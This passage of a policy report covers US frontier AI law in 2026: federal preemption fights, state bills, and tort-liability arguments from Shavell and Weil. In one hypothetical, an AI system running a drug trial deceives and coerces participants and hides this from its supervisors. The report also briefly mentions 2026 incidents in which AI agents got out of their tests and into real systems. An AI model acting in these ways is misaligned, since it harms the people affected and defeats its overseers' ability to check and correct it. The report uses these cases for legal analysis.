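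Dividing regulation between Congress and the states protects frontier safety only if the federal duties take effect before the state ones end, and states might stop regulating catastrophic risk before Congress acts. Fiefia seems aware of this danger, since he plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill in Utah and signed a letter against the June draft of the federal bill. At the panel he also criticised the June draft's three-year preemption clause.

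### Which groups accepted the exchange

The June draft had little support outside industry. The trade groups BSA and ITI supported it, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO objected. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said that "any attempt to tie the hands of states" in protecting workers was unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. On 16 June, 203 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

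Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight, which had campaigned for the GUARD Act, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws for nothing in return. That was too harsh, since the draft kept many of those laws and created federal audits. But her opposition shows that a group committed to child safety could reject preemption even though the sponsors promised to let states keep protecting children.

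Several groups changed their position in July. Public Knowledge praised the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors limited preemption to catastrophic risk, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, a release from Lori Trahan's office. Another release from her office, *What They're Saying*, quotes praise from AVERI, the youth group Encode and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had helped expose the flaws in the Cruz–Blackburn exemptions. Anton Leicht, who is usually sceptical of coalitions, thought the bill "actually worth going for". A sponsor's press release naturally leaves out the critics, but several of the people it quotes asked for further changes.

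The Alliance for a Better Future, the coalition of conservative family and child safety groups, also praised the bill. It specifically welcomed the safety plans, incident reports and independent oversight, so it was endorsing federal frontier rules as well as accepting the exemption for child safety laws.

None of these groups agreed to give up state frontier laws in return for child safety measures alone. Those that accepted preemption wanted federal frontier duties in exchange. Blackburn and the White House were more willing to trade than the campaigners were. The campaigners' position is therefore only partly reassuring, because senators can pass a deal that campaigners dislike.

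### The position in December 2026

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science Committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November. The Science Committee had approved 11 less contentious parts of the original draft, and he thought the bill could then join them in a single package for a December floor vote.

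The election changed those plans. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her revisions. The new version would include floor preemption, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. The July bill will expire with this Congress, so Trahan will have to introduce her version in the next one. Democrats will control the House, but they will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need.

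## Whether harm-based law can govern a model before its release

With no federal frontier AI law in force, much of the legal pressure on American developers comes from harm-based rules, which apply once someone has been injured or deceived, or has used AI in a prohibited way. The families suing OpenAI over their children's deaths rely on these rules, as do state attorneys general.

Harm-based rules can influence a model before its release, but only indirectly. A developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and might run a test that no statute requires. How well this works depends on how much of the damage the developer expects to pay for.

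A suit for damages normally needs a victim, proof that the defendant caused the injury, and a defendant with enough money to pay. A chatbot lawsuit has a known victim, a stored conversation that a jury can read, and a rich company to sue, although OpenAI disputes causation. A test for a frontier risk would be most useful before anyone has been hurt, when there may be no earlier case from which to estimate the danger. The danger can also begin while the company is using the model internally, before the model has any customers who could be injured or misled. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured an outsider before release, and a company in that position can sue, but only after the damage has happened.

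### Shavell's four conditions

Economists of law have a standard way to decide when a government should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should regulate safety beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; final version 1984) compares the two on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

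Liability has an advantage over regulation in its use of knowledge, because a developer usually understands its own model better than any official does, and a regulator who writes one rule for every company will ask too much of some and too little of others. But officials know things that developers don't, such as which steps in making a weapon are hard. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, allows for this by dividing the harm into one part that only the firm can estimate and another that only the regulator can. A firm's limited assets already reduce the care it takes, and it will take even less if it underestimates the part that only the regulator can estimate.

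The chance that a company will escape a lawsuit favours regulation over liability, at least for weapons. Shavell notes that injurers may escape suit when harms are widely dispersed or hard to trace. Suppose a terrorist used three companies' models to design a pathogen and destroyed the records, and each model was equally likely to have supplied the crucial step. Courts traditionally require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all three companies could escape, since each has only a one-third chance of being responsible. Courts have sometimes divided damages by market share instead. A cyberattack by a company's own AI agents is easier to trace, since the company keeps logs.

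Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation. Courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors have to check careful and careless firms alike. Shavell (2012) develops this point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Lawsuits themselves are expensive, however. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. For frontier AI, avoiding inspections also saves little, because only a few companies train models above the usual legal thresholds, and supervising five or ten developers costs far less than supervising millions of drivers.

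Shavell concluded that governments had broadly been right to leave everyday accidents mainly to lawsuits and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. Frontier AI looks more like those hazards, mostly because of the remaining condition, whether the responsible party can pay for the harm.

### The arithmetic of a $2 billion precaution

Shavell's model starts with a firm that spends *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes harm *h*. Society wants to keep the total of the two costs as low as possible:

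x + p(x)h

A firm that always pays for the harm it causes has the same goal. But a firm with assets *y* can't pay more than *y*, and its victims sue only with probability *q*. It therefore minimises a smaller total:

x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)

In one hypothetical case, a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $2 billion precaution would halve that chance. In another, a chatbot defect will cause $1 billion of harm on average, all of which the company can pay, and a $0.2 billion fix would halve that harm. Victims always sue in both cases.

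| | Catastrophe | Chatbot defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer's expected liability | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Saving to society | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Saving to the developer in liability | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion |
| What the developer does | Declines the precaution | Makes the fix |

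Liability works well in the chatbot case, but in the catastrophe case the developer turns down a precaution worth two and a half times its cost, because 95 percent of the damage would fall on people it could never compensate.

A negligence rule helps a little, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. By buying the precaution, the developer would avoid its whole expected liability of $0.5 billion, but that is still much less than $2 billion.

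The result depends on the size of the firm. Under a rule that always makes the developer pay, the precaution would be worth buying for a company with assets of $400 billion, and the largest technology companies are worth more than that. But much of a company's market value reflects investors' confidence in its future, which a trillion-dollar disaster would destroy. Developers have other reasons to be careful, since executives care about their reputations and their own lives. The example shows only that the threat of damages adds little to those reasons.

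Shavell's model also suggests how to combine lawsuits with regulation. If firms can pay for most of the harm, a legislature can set a fairly modest safety standard, because the fear of lawsuits will push the more dangerous firms beyond it. If firms can pay for very little, no firm does more than the standard requires, so the legislature has to set the standard as if lawsuits did not exist. A modest standard plus liability is therefore a reasonable policy for harms from companion chatbots but a poor one for the risk of engineered pandemics.

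### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that ordinary damages fail here. According to the abstract of his *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He proposes charging developers for such a catastrophe before it happens, when a smaller accident reveals that they were risking one.

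Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of a company that deploys an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

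But the jury also learns that the system was willing to deceive its operators, and finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Weil would have the company pay that amount as punitive damages, $20 million to each participant. A company that expected such awards would have a reason to look for signs of deception before deployment.

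American courts would find it hard to make this award. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to approve sums many times larger than ordinary damages, whereas this award would be 200 times larger. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules, but he prefers legislation because developers need to know the rules before they release a model. A statute would have to allow punitive damages without proof of recklessness, permit very large multiples and set out how juries should estimate a disaster that did not occur.

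That last estimate would involve a lot of guesswork. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate when deciding how strict to be, and has to make it earlier, without the information available after the system has failed. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks regulators can avoid the problem, but it helps less with getting a developer to act before release, since the developer has to guess a future jury's estimate.

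The proposal also needs near misses to be fairly common. In Weil's example, the company faces the full $2 billion in advance only if an accident like the drug trial is certain to happen. If there is a one-in-ten chance of such an accident, the expected charge falls to $0.2 billion. A court could correct for this by multiplying the award by ten, which is what Shavell recommends when injurers often escape liability, but then the limit on ability to pay returns. The developer in the earlier example created $10 billion of expected harm and has $50 billion. It could pay the full charge only if the chance of a near miss was at least one in five:

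$10 billion ÷ 0.2 = $50 billion

Weil concedes that his approach works badly if warning accidents are unlikely, and that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the second worry too, that companies might eliminate the warning accidents but leave the catastrophic risk in place. A developer could, for instance, bar its model from clinical trials without making it any more honest. The suggested answer is to award the largest damages for accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe, so that a company can avoid them only by fixing that cause. This is sensible, but it gives the jury another difficult thing to estimate.

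The 2026 break-ins look like the near misses Weil had in mind, because the agents got out of their tests and into real systems. A jury applying his rule in a suit over one of the break-ins would have to decide how likely it was that the same failure would have caused much greater harm.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil combines punitive damages with strict liability, which applies even to a careful company. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities that already carry strict liability because they are uncommon and remain dangerous even when done carefully. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to invent better precautions, whereas a negligence rule may require only those that the industry already knows. This is an advantage because, as Weil says, nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

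Weil would also require insurance, and the required coverage would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it bought a policy or showed enough capital to cover itself. An insurer asked to write such a policy would want evidence about the model's risks before release. Weil calls the idea a hybrid of liability and regulation, and he still included it in the framework he presented at a February 2026 talk, Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

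Insurance could in principle make the $2 billion precaution worthwhile for the developer, but probably no insurer could pay a trillion-dollar claim. An insurer covering the whole $1 trillion would charge at least $10 billion without the precaution and about $5 billion with it, so the developer would save more than it spent. If the law required only $100 billion of cover, the precaution would save the developer about $0.5 billion in premiums and $0.25 billion in expected losses of its own, which is less than the precaution costs. Cover and the developer's assets would together have to reach $400 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

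A legislature would also have to give insurers access to the model. Shavell warns that when insurers cannot observe how careful a client is, full cover reduces the client's incentive to take care. With access, the insurer's inspectors would do much the same work as independent auditors, the third of the five grades of frontier safety provision. Because Weil's requirement applies at deployment, a statute would need to impose it earlier to cover internal use.

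Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. They suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. The Act makes nuclear operators buy insurance but caps their liability, so the public bears the cost of the worst accidents. Weil, responding to them, objects that such a cap removes the incentive for safety where it matters most. He is right about incentives, but a cap does little harm if the company could never have paid more anyway and someone else is checking its safety.

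Weil's position is closer to his opponents' than his paper's title suggests. He accepts, as exceptions, that some direct regulation may be necessary for open-source releases and for protecting models against hackers working for foreign governments.

### Duties to design a safe product

Product liability law already imposes a duty before sale. In many states, a plaintiff can prove a design defective by showing that the manufacturer could reasonably have used a safer one. Engineers therefore have to consider safety while designing the product, but courts usually review their choices only after someone is hurt.

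A legislature can impose the same duty without requiring that someone be injured before it is enforced. California's AB 1064 would have done this for companion chatbots, and the EU does it for frontier models. An American law for frontier models would need to give an official the power to sue or demand records before any accident, and to define what counts as a defect in a model that has no single purpose.

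Comparing a model with a safer design works better for some dangers than for others. An official might show that the developer could have left certain virology papers out of the training data. For loss of control, there may be no known design that reliably prevents it, and the only safer choice may be not to release or train the model. A court might hesitate to call a product defective on the ground that it should not exist. The statute would therefore have to specify that waiting counts as a reasonable alternative, because otherwise the developer's duty would be weakest for the dangers it understands least.

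### What happened with drugs and cars

Early drug law was closer to consumer protection than to prior approval. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for infections that contained a poisonous solvent, and over 100 patients died. No federal law required the company to test the medicine for toxicity. Officials could seize it only because it was mislabelled as an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Similarly, the FTC would have to find a broken promise about testing before it could use its deception power against a frontier developer.

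Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could then sell it unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected in time. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required manufacturers to obtain the FDA's approval before sale. An FDA reviewer had kept thalidomide off the American market, but its distributor had already supplied it to thousands of American patients as an experimental drug. The 1962 law therefore tightened the rules for testing as well as for sale. A frontier AI law that applied only from a model's release would leave a similar gap in the rules for testing.

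Congress authorised federal safety standards for cars in 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, but it did not require the government to approve new models before they are sold. As with car seats, manufacturers certify their own products, and the government can order a recall if it finds a defect.

In both industries, the public could see the injuries, and politicians used them to justify duties that applied whether or not anyone had been hurt. This supports the child safety campaigners' hope that lawsuits over chatbots will lead to testing. But Congress went on to regulate the same products that had caused those injuries, whereas a death linked to a companion chatbot gives legislators little reason to ask about pathogens. The disasters were also small enough for the country to learn from them and try again. Congress took a quarter of a century, and another disaster,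 to move from the 1938 system to full approval.

Testers in 1937 also knew what to look for, since a simple animal test would have revealed the poison. Weil argues that no set of rules could ensure the safety of arbitrarily capable AI, short of a global ban on developing models beyond some level. That is a serious objection to a federal rulebook modelled on car standards, which would need to specify tests that experts have not yet devised. It is less serious for approval on the drug model, where the company has to produce the evidence, and if it can't, the FDA can keep the drug off the market without knowing how to invent a safe one. With frontier AI, this might keep some models from ever being released, and Congress would have to decide whether to accept that.

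The White House briefly considered something similar after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, saying that an order might let companies release models "after they've been proven safe". The June order only set up a voluntary scheme. A president can invite companies to submit their models, but a statute based on drug regulation would have to put the burden of proof on the developer, let an agency refuse approval, and pay for staff who can judge the evidence. A statute based on car regulation would need agreed tests and a power of recall. Recall works for a model on a company's own servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

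### Uses or models

Some opponents of frontier rules think the law should target what people do with AI instead of governing a model before release, because the danger comes from the use. They would hold a hospital responsible for its diagnostic tool and a thief for a fraudulent email, but hold the developer of a general tool no more responsible than the maker of a word processor. Rules on uses also put the duty on the company that knows the setting where the AI is used, and small developers don't have to anticipate everything a stranger might do with their models.

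Governor Newsom used a version of this argument in 2024 when he vetoed California's first frontier bill, SB 1047. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He also warned, in a passage that CSIS quotes, that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The second complaint is a fair criticism of computing thresholds, but it supports covering more models, or choosing them by what they can do, rather than leaving them unregulated.

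Regulating uses makes sense for hiring, lending and medical advice, where the harm depends on the setting and the victim can usually identify the company that made the decision. It is much weaker against severe misuse. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, so another law against that use would not deter someone willing to commit mass murder, and the duty to test would again not apply to the developer. Regulating uses is even less suited to loss of control, because nobody chose the harmful use.

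A use-based law could still do more than its supporters usually intend if it treated a developer's own activities as uses. A legislature could list running autonomous agents on a company's network, or using AI to build new AI models, as high-risk uses that require their own safeguards. Lori Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act does some of this for AI that builds new models. A law like this could apply to a model months before its release, or to one the company never sold. It would be least useful for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because others could remove the safeguards after publication and use the model in private. A rule meant to influence such a model has to apply before the developer publishes the weights.

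## Which frontier safety rules became law, and under which frame

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place duties on frontier developers before any harm occurs. All three laws are mainly about catastrophic risk, and Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in each state. Legislators in three Republican states proposed bills that combined similar duties with child protection, but none became law.

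A bill's frame shows in the harms its duties cover and in the reasons its sponsors give publicly. These can differ, as they did in Utah.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener's first frontier bill in California, SB 1047, would have required more of developers than any state law since. According to CSIS, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, as well as some cheaper fine-tuned models. Developers would have had to assess a model before using or releasing it, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down completely. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check their customers' identities. Fines for violations that caused harm could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for repeat violations.

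SB 1047 belongs at the fourth of the five grades because it would have required developers to assess their models before release. Its shutdown requirement brings it close to the fifth, but the developer would have controlled the shutdown, and the attorney general would have needed a court order to stop a release.

California's SB 1047 was framed around preventing catastrophe, and the harms it listed included mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million in damage. Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and much of the industry fought it. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

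Wiener's replacement bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It kept the focus on catastrophe and added loss of control to the list of dangers, but dropped the shutdown duty and the rules for computing providers. Developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. SB 53 is therefore at the second grade, because it requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, but not to use one.

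The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS found that only xAI and OpenAI had models large enough to count. Those estimates probably miss some models, because developers seldom publish their training figures.

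The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires disclosure, as its title suggests. When Newsom signed it, he presented it as a balance between protecting communities and letting California's AI industry thrive. Catastrophic risk was still the reason for the law, but Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, could sign a disclosure rule without accepting that the state should control model releases.

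### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed Alex Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was debating the moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite parts of it. Such changes, called chapter amendments in New York, give the governor a great deal of power over a bill's text because she can veto the bill if legislators don't agree to them.

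Between the first version and the final law, the RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing high-risk models, its outside evaluations and its whistleblower protection. The version that passed in June allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final terms cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

An earlier version of the law also covered distilled models, which developers train cheaply on the outputs of a larger model, if the developers spent at least $5 million on computing. CSIS thinks legislators were responding to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. The final law omits this rule. CSIS sees some sense in the omission, because a developer might make a small, dangerous model by another method, but it leaves the law not covering such models at all, whatever the method.

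Some of the changes strengthened the act. It now counts an incident as catastrophic at 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in the earlier text, and it covers loss of control. Developers generally have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Hochul said the law builds on California's and holds the largest developers to their safety plans, so it is also framed around catastrophic risk, with some of the populist demand for accountability.

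Illinois's SB 315, which passed in 2026, uses the same definition of catastrophe and California's reporting deadlines. It also requires annual outside audits from 2028, which puts it at the third grade. The three laws describe nearly the same dangers, so the frame can't explain why Illinois kept an audit requirement that California and New York removed.

Two other California bills dealt with whether people could trust the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers that volunteered, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. In those versions, neither bill would have required frontier developers to commission audits. The sponsors made arguments about the quality of checking that would apply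 equally to a hiring tool.

AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026) reports that the Connecticut Senate voted 32 to 4 to pass SB 5, a 97-page bill covering employment, companion chatbots, young people's social media and oversight of frontier AI. The vote is poor evidence of support for frontier oversight, since a senator might have voted for the bill because of the chatbot rules alone.

### Utah's two plans

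Doug Fiefia's HB 286, with separate plans for public safety and child protection, is the clearest test of combining the frames. Fiefia used to manage a team at Google that helped companies adopt an early AI model. In AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026), he said he came away thinking "Big Tech cares about their bottom line", so he also drew on the populist frame.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the substitute text of HB 286, required both plans from developers that had at least $500 million in revenue and had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations.

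| | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to write one | Every large frontier developer | Those that run a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors are likely to use |
| Harm it covers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Death, injury or severe emotional distress of a minor, where a human who behaved like the chatbot would count as reckless or worse |
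| Before release | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Use inside the company | The plan must cover it, with a report to the state every three months | Not covered |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | 15 days |

HB 286 would have enforced both plans in the same way. A developer that broke its duties would have faced a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and the bill would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers. One state office would have received reports about children and about loss of control. The bill would therefore have created in a single step the shared system that Danny Weiss hopes child safety rules will lead to.

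The bill also prohibited materially false or misleading statements about either kind of risk. If a developer skipped a promised bioweapons test, Utah's attorney general could probably have sued without proving that the promise mattered to buyers, which the FTC must prove.

HB 286 belongs at the second grade. It required developers to publish their assessments before releasing a model, which is a stronger requirement than publishing a general plan. However, developers chose the tests themselves and could release the model regardless of the results.

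The child protection plan left out many chatbots that children use. It would have applied to ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used, but probably not to Character.AI, which Sewell Setzer used, because that company is much smaller. A start-up that built a companion chatbot on another developer's model would have had no obligations under the plan.

### The White House memo

Fiefia argued for the bill mostly by talking about children. He told Deseret News (2026) that HB 286 and a separate chatbot bill came "from the same place", because AI was shaping children's lives and the rules had not caught up. At the committee hearing in January 2026, he told the story of Adam Raine (Cabrera, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*, 2026). He told it again on the House floor, where he said the company had released its model two weeks early to beat a competitor and had not followed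 its own safety protocols (Utah Public Radio, *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*, 2026). If this is true, it is a good argument for both halves of the bill, since a company that skips safety checks to beat a competitor might also skip the one for bioweapons.

After the committee vote, the White House opposed the bill in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which gives no legal reason and names no clause. Fiefia told NPR that he had received no explanation (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). White House officials had spoken to him several times over two weeks, but a source told Axios that they offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

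The House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" HB 286, which put it on hold, and members never took a final vote. PBS Utah confirms that the bill never left the House, so Broadband Breakfast's account that it died in the Senate is mistaken.

Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group that supported the bill, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Her explanation seems right, because the bill had met no opposition in committee. But some Utah Republicans had their own objections. Daniel McCay, the state senator Fiefia was challenging in a primary, told AP that the bill went beyond child safety and "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business".

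HB 438, which would have set safety requirements for companion chatbots, failed in the same session. Its failure is some evidence against the idea, suggested by McCay's first complaint, that a bill about children alone would have done better.

House Speaker Mike Schultz said legislators would keep studying HB 286 and that he understood the administration's concerns. Fiefia told Bloomberg Government he was not discouraged (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*), and he plans to introduce a frontier bill again.

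### Whether children were a cover for frontier rules

The Dossier, which had called Humans First "astroturf", made a similar charge about Utah. *The AI Safety Racket* claims that left-wing activists use children to "smuggle" AI regulation into Republican states, and calls the child safety language in HB 286 "window dressing". It makes three main points:

- The bill applied only to very large frontier developers, which would be a strange limit for a law about children.
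- Its frontier duties closely followed California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported.
- Encode, which campaigned for the bill, gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 five days before he introduced it.

The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit ally of Encode that promotes AI safety laws, hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House to lobby for HB 286, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. The nonprofit's chief executive had spent seven years at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Encode and the Secure AI Project commissioned a poll that found 91 percent support among Republicans, and Encode then cited it in mass text messages to voters.

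The point about scope is the best of the three, because someone whose only aim was to protect children would have included the smaller companion apps. But any legislator who read the bill or its launch announcement would have known that it also imposed frontier duties. The bill puts the public safety plan before the child protection plan, and the announcement, published in Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, mentions both.

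The campaign for HB 286 emphasized child safety more than the bill's text did. When Americans for Responsible Innovation attacked the White House memo, its president, Brad Carson, spoke only of protecting young people. A voter who relied on such statements could reasonably have thought that HB 286 was a children's bill, and might have felt misled on learning about its bioweapons provisions. This is a real drawback of combining the frames, and opponents can easily exploit it.

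The donation shows that Encode wanted Fiefia to succeed, but not that Encode bought the bill. He had his own reason to regulate the industry, and the bill is too long to have been drafted in five days. Fiefia did not respond to the Washington Examiner's request for comment. He has said publicly that children are already using AI without adequate rules, and he told voters that standing up for states' rights matters most when his own party holds the White House. Encode said it had worked with "survivor parents on both sides of the aisle", and the Secure AI Project said it was proud to help protect both children and the public. Both groups openly defended combining child protection with public safety, but they didn't explain why the child protection plan left out smaller companies.

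### Nebraska and Tennessee

The same two groups lobbied for combined bills in Nebraska and Tennessee, according to public records cited in the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026).

Nebraska's LB 1083 merged the two plans into one "public safety and child protection plan". According to a Nebraska Legislature summary, it covered large frontier developers and any chatbot provider with at least 10 million monthly US users, so it avoided part of the gap in Utah's bill. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Tanya Storer, gave the two dangers equal weight in her *Introducer's Statement of Intent*.

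LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) records that a committee sent LB 1083 to the floor in March 2026 and that the legislature shelved it on 17 April. Three days earlier, the governor had signed *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which contains a separate law on conversational AI safety. Its sponsor, Mike Jacobson, chaired the committee that had handled LB 1083. Nebraska therefore regulated chatbots but not frontier models, the outcome that worries critics of child safety framing. This one case doesn't show that the chatbot law made legislators lose interest in LB 1083, because the White House was also opposing frontier rules in Republican states. Storer later proposed a study of what Nebraska should do about AI risks to public safety.

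Tennessee's bill got further. Its Senate sponsor, the Republican Ken Yager, told a committee in March that the bill was "dear to my heart" and that "it protects children". The trade group NetChoice argued that the bill's frontier duties fell "well outside any child safety exception" in Trump's executive order. According to the Daily Signal, Yager told the Senate two weeks later that the White House had called that morning, and he offered an amendment at its suggestion.

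Accounts of the changes to the Tennessee bill conflict. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes an amendment that removed the rules for frontier models. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes a bill that still required large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risk but defined that risk more narrowly. The two articles may be describing different amendments.

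The Tennessee House passed its version by 94 votes to 0 on 16 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but the Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before, and it died there. The White House, which had refused to discuss changes to Utah's bill, proposed some to Tennessee's. The bill failed even though the sponsor accepted them.

Framing a bill as child protection does not reliably spare it White House opposition, even when the bill imposes no frontier safety duties. The Daily Signal reports that White House officials contacted the speaker of the Florida House about opposing Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, which included protections for minors. In Missouri, an official told the sponsor of an AI liability bill that some of its penalties were "a bit steep", and fellow Republicans warned him that the state might lose federal broadband money.

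### Party control and developers' support

The coding of the seven bills with clear frontier duties looks like this.

| Bill | Frame | Highest grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | 4 | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, with transparency as the remedy | 2 | Became law in 2025 without compulsory outside evaluation |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk and accountability of large developers | 2 | Became law in 2025 without its release ban, outside evaluation or whistleblower protection |
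| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk, with outside checking as part of the remedy | 3 | Became law in 2026 with annual audits from 2028 |
| Utah HB 286 | Children and catastrophe in the text, mostly children in speeches | 2 | Died in the House in 2026 |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Children and public safety equally | 2 | Died on the floor in 2026 |
| Tennessee SB 2171 and HB 1898 | Children and catastrophe in the text, mostly children in speeches | 2, before the amendments | Passed the House in 2026, died in the Senate |

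Every enacted law was framed around catastrophic risk, but this doesn't show that the frame works better than child safety. Party control explains the results equally well, because all the enacted laws come from Democratic states and all the combined bills in the table come from Republican ones. The White House could put pressure on legislators in Utah and Tennessee who needed its goodwill, but it had much less influence over Hochul or Newsom.

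Separating the effect of the frame from the effect of party would require a bill about catastrophe alone in a Republican state, or a combined bill in a Democratic one. Connecticut's SB 5 comes closest to the second, and it passed the state Senate easily. That vote, along with those in the Utah committee and the Tennessee House, suggests that legislators don't object to combining the two subjects. The combined bills in Republican states failed when party leaders had to choose between them and the White House.

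Developers' support probably explains the content of the enacted laws better than any frame does. CSIS found that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. In 2025, Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law to influence these debates, and then supported SB 53. CSIS counts Anthropic's proposal among the lightest it compared. Fiefia's launch announcement likewise said that most AI companies had already promised to write safety plans. Catastrophic risk arguments may therefore have succeeded partly because the laws demanded little new. The laws still matter because a company can abandon a voluntary plan when a competitor gets ahead, but has to keep following one that the law requires.

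Illinois is the main exception, because its audits give outsiders a power that developers had managed to remove elsewhere. SB 315 is therefore the best evidence that a legislature can require more than companies already do without framing the rules mainly around child safety.

Child safety and populist arguments still helped these laws indirectly, because they did much to defeat the moratorium. The Senate struck it before any of the three states' governors signed. Catastrophic risk campaigners got duties written into state law, and parents, populists and state officials helped keep states free to enforce them.

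## Which AI policies survived changes of administration

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are too new to have faced a change of government, so older AI and internet policies are a better guide to what lasts. It is easy to miscount which of these survived, because a new government can rename an office without changing its work, or keep a legal power but use it for something else. The most important test for frontier safety is whether a policy still requires developers to do anything.

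The outcomes below run to December 2026.

| Policy | Main frame | Legal instrument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
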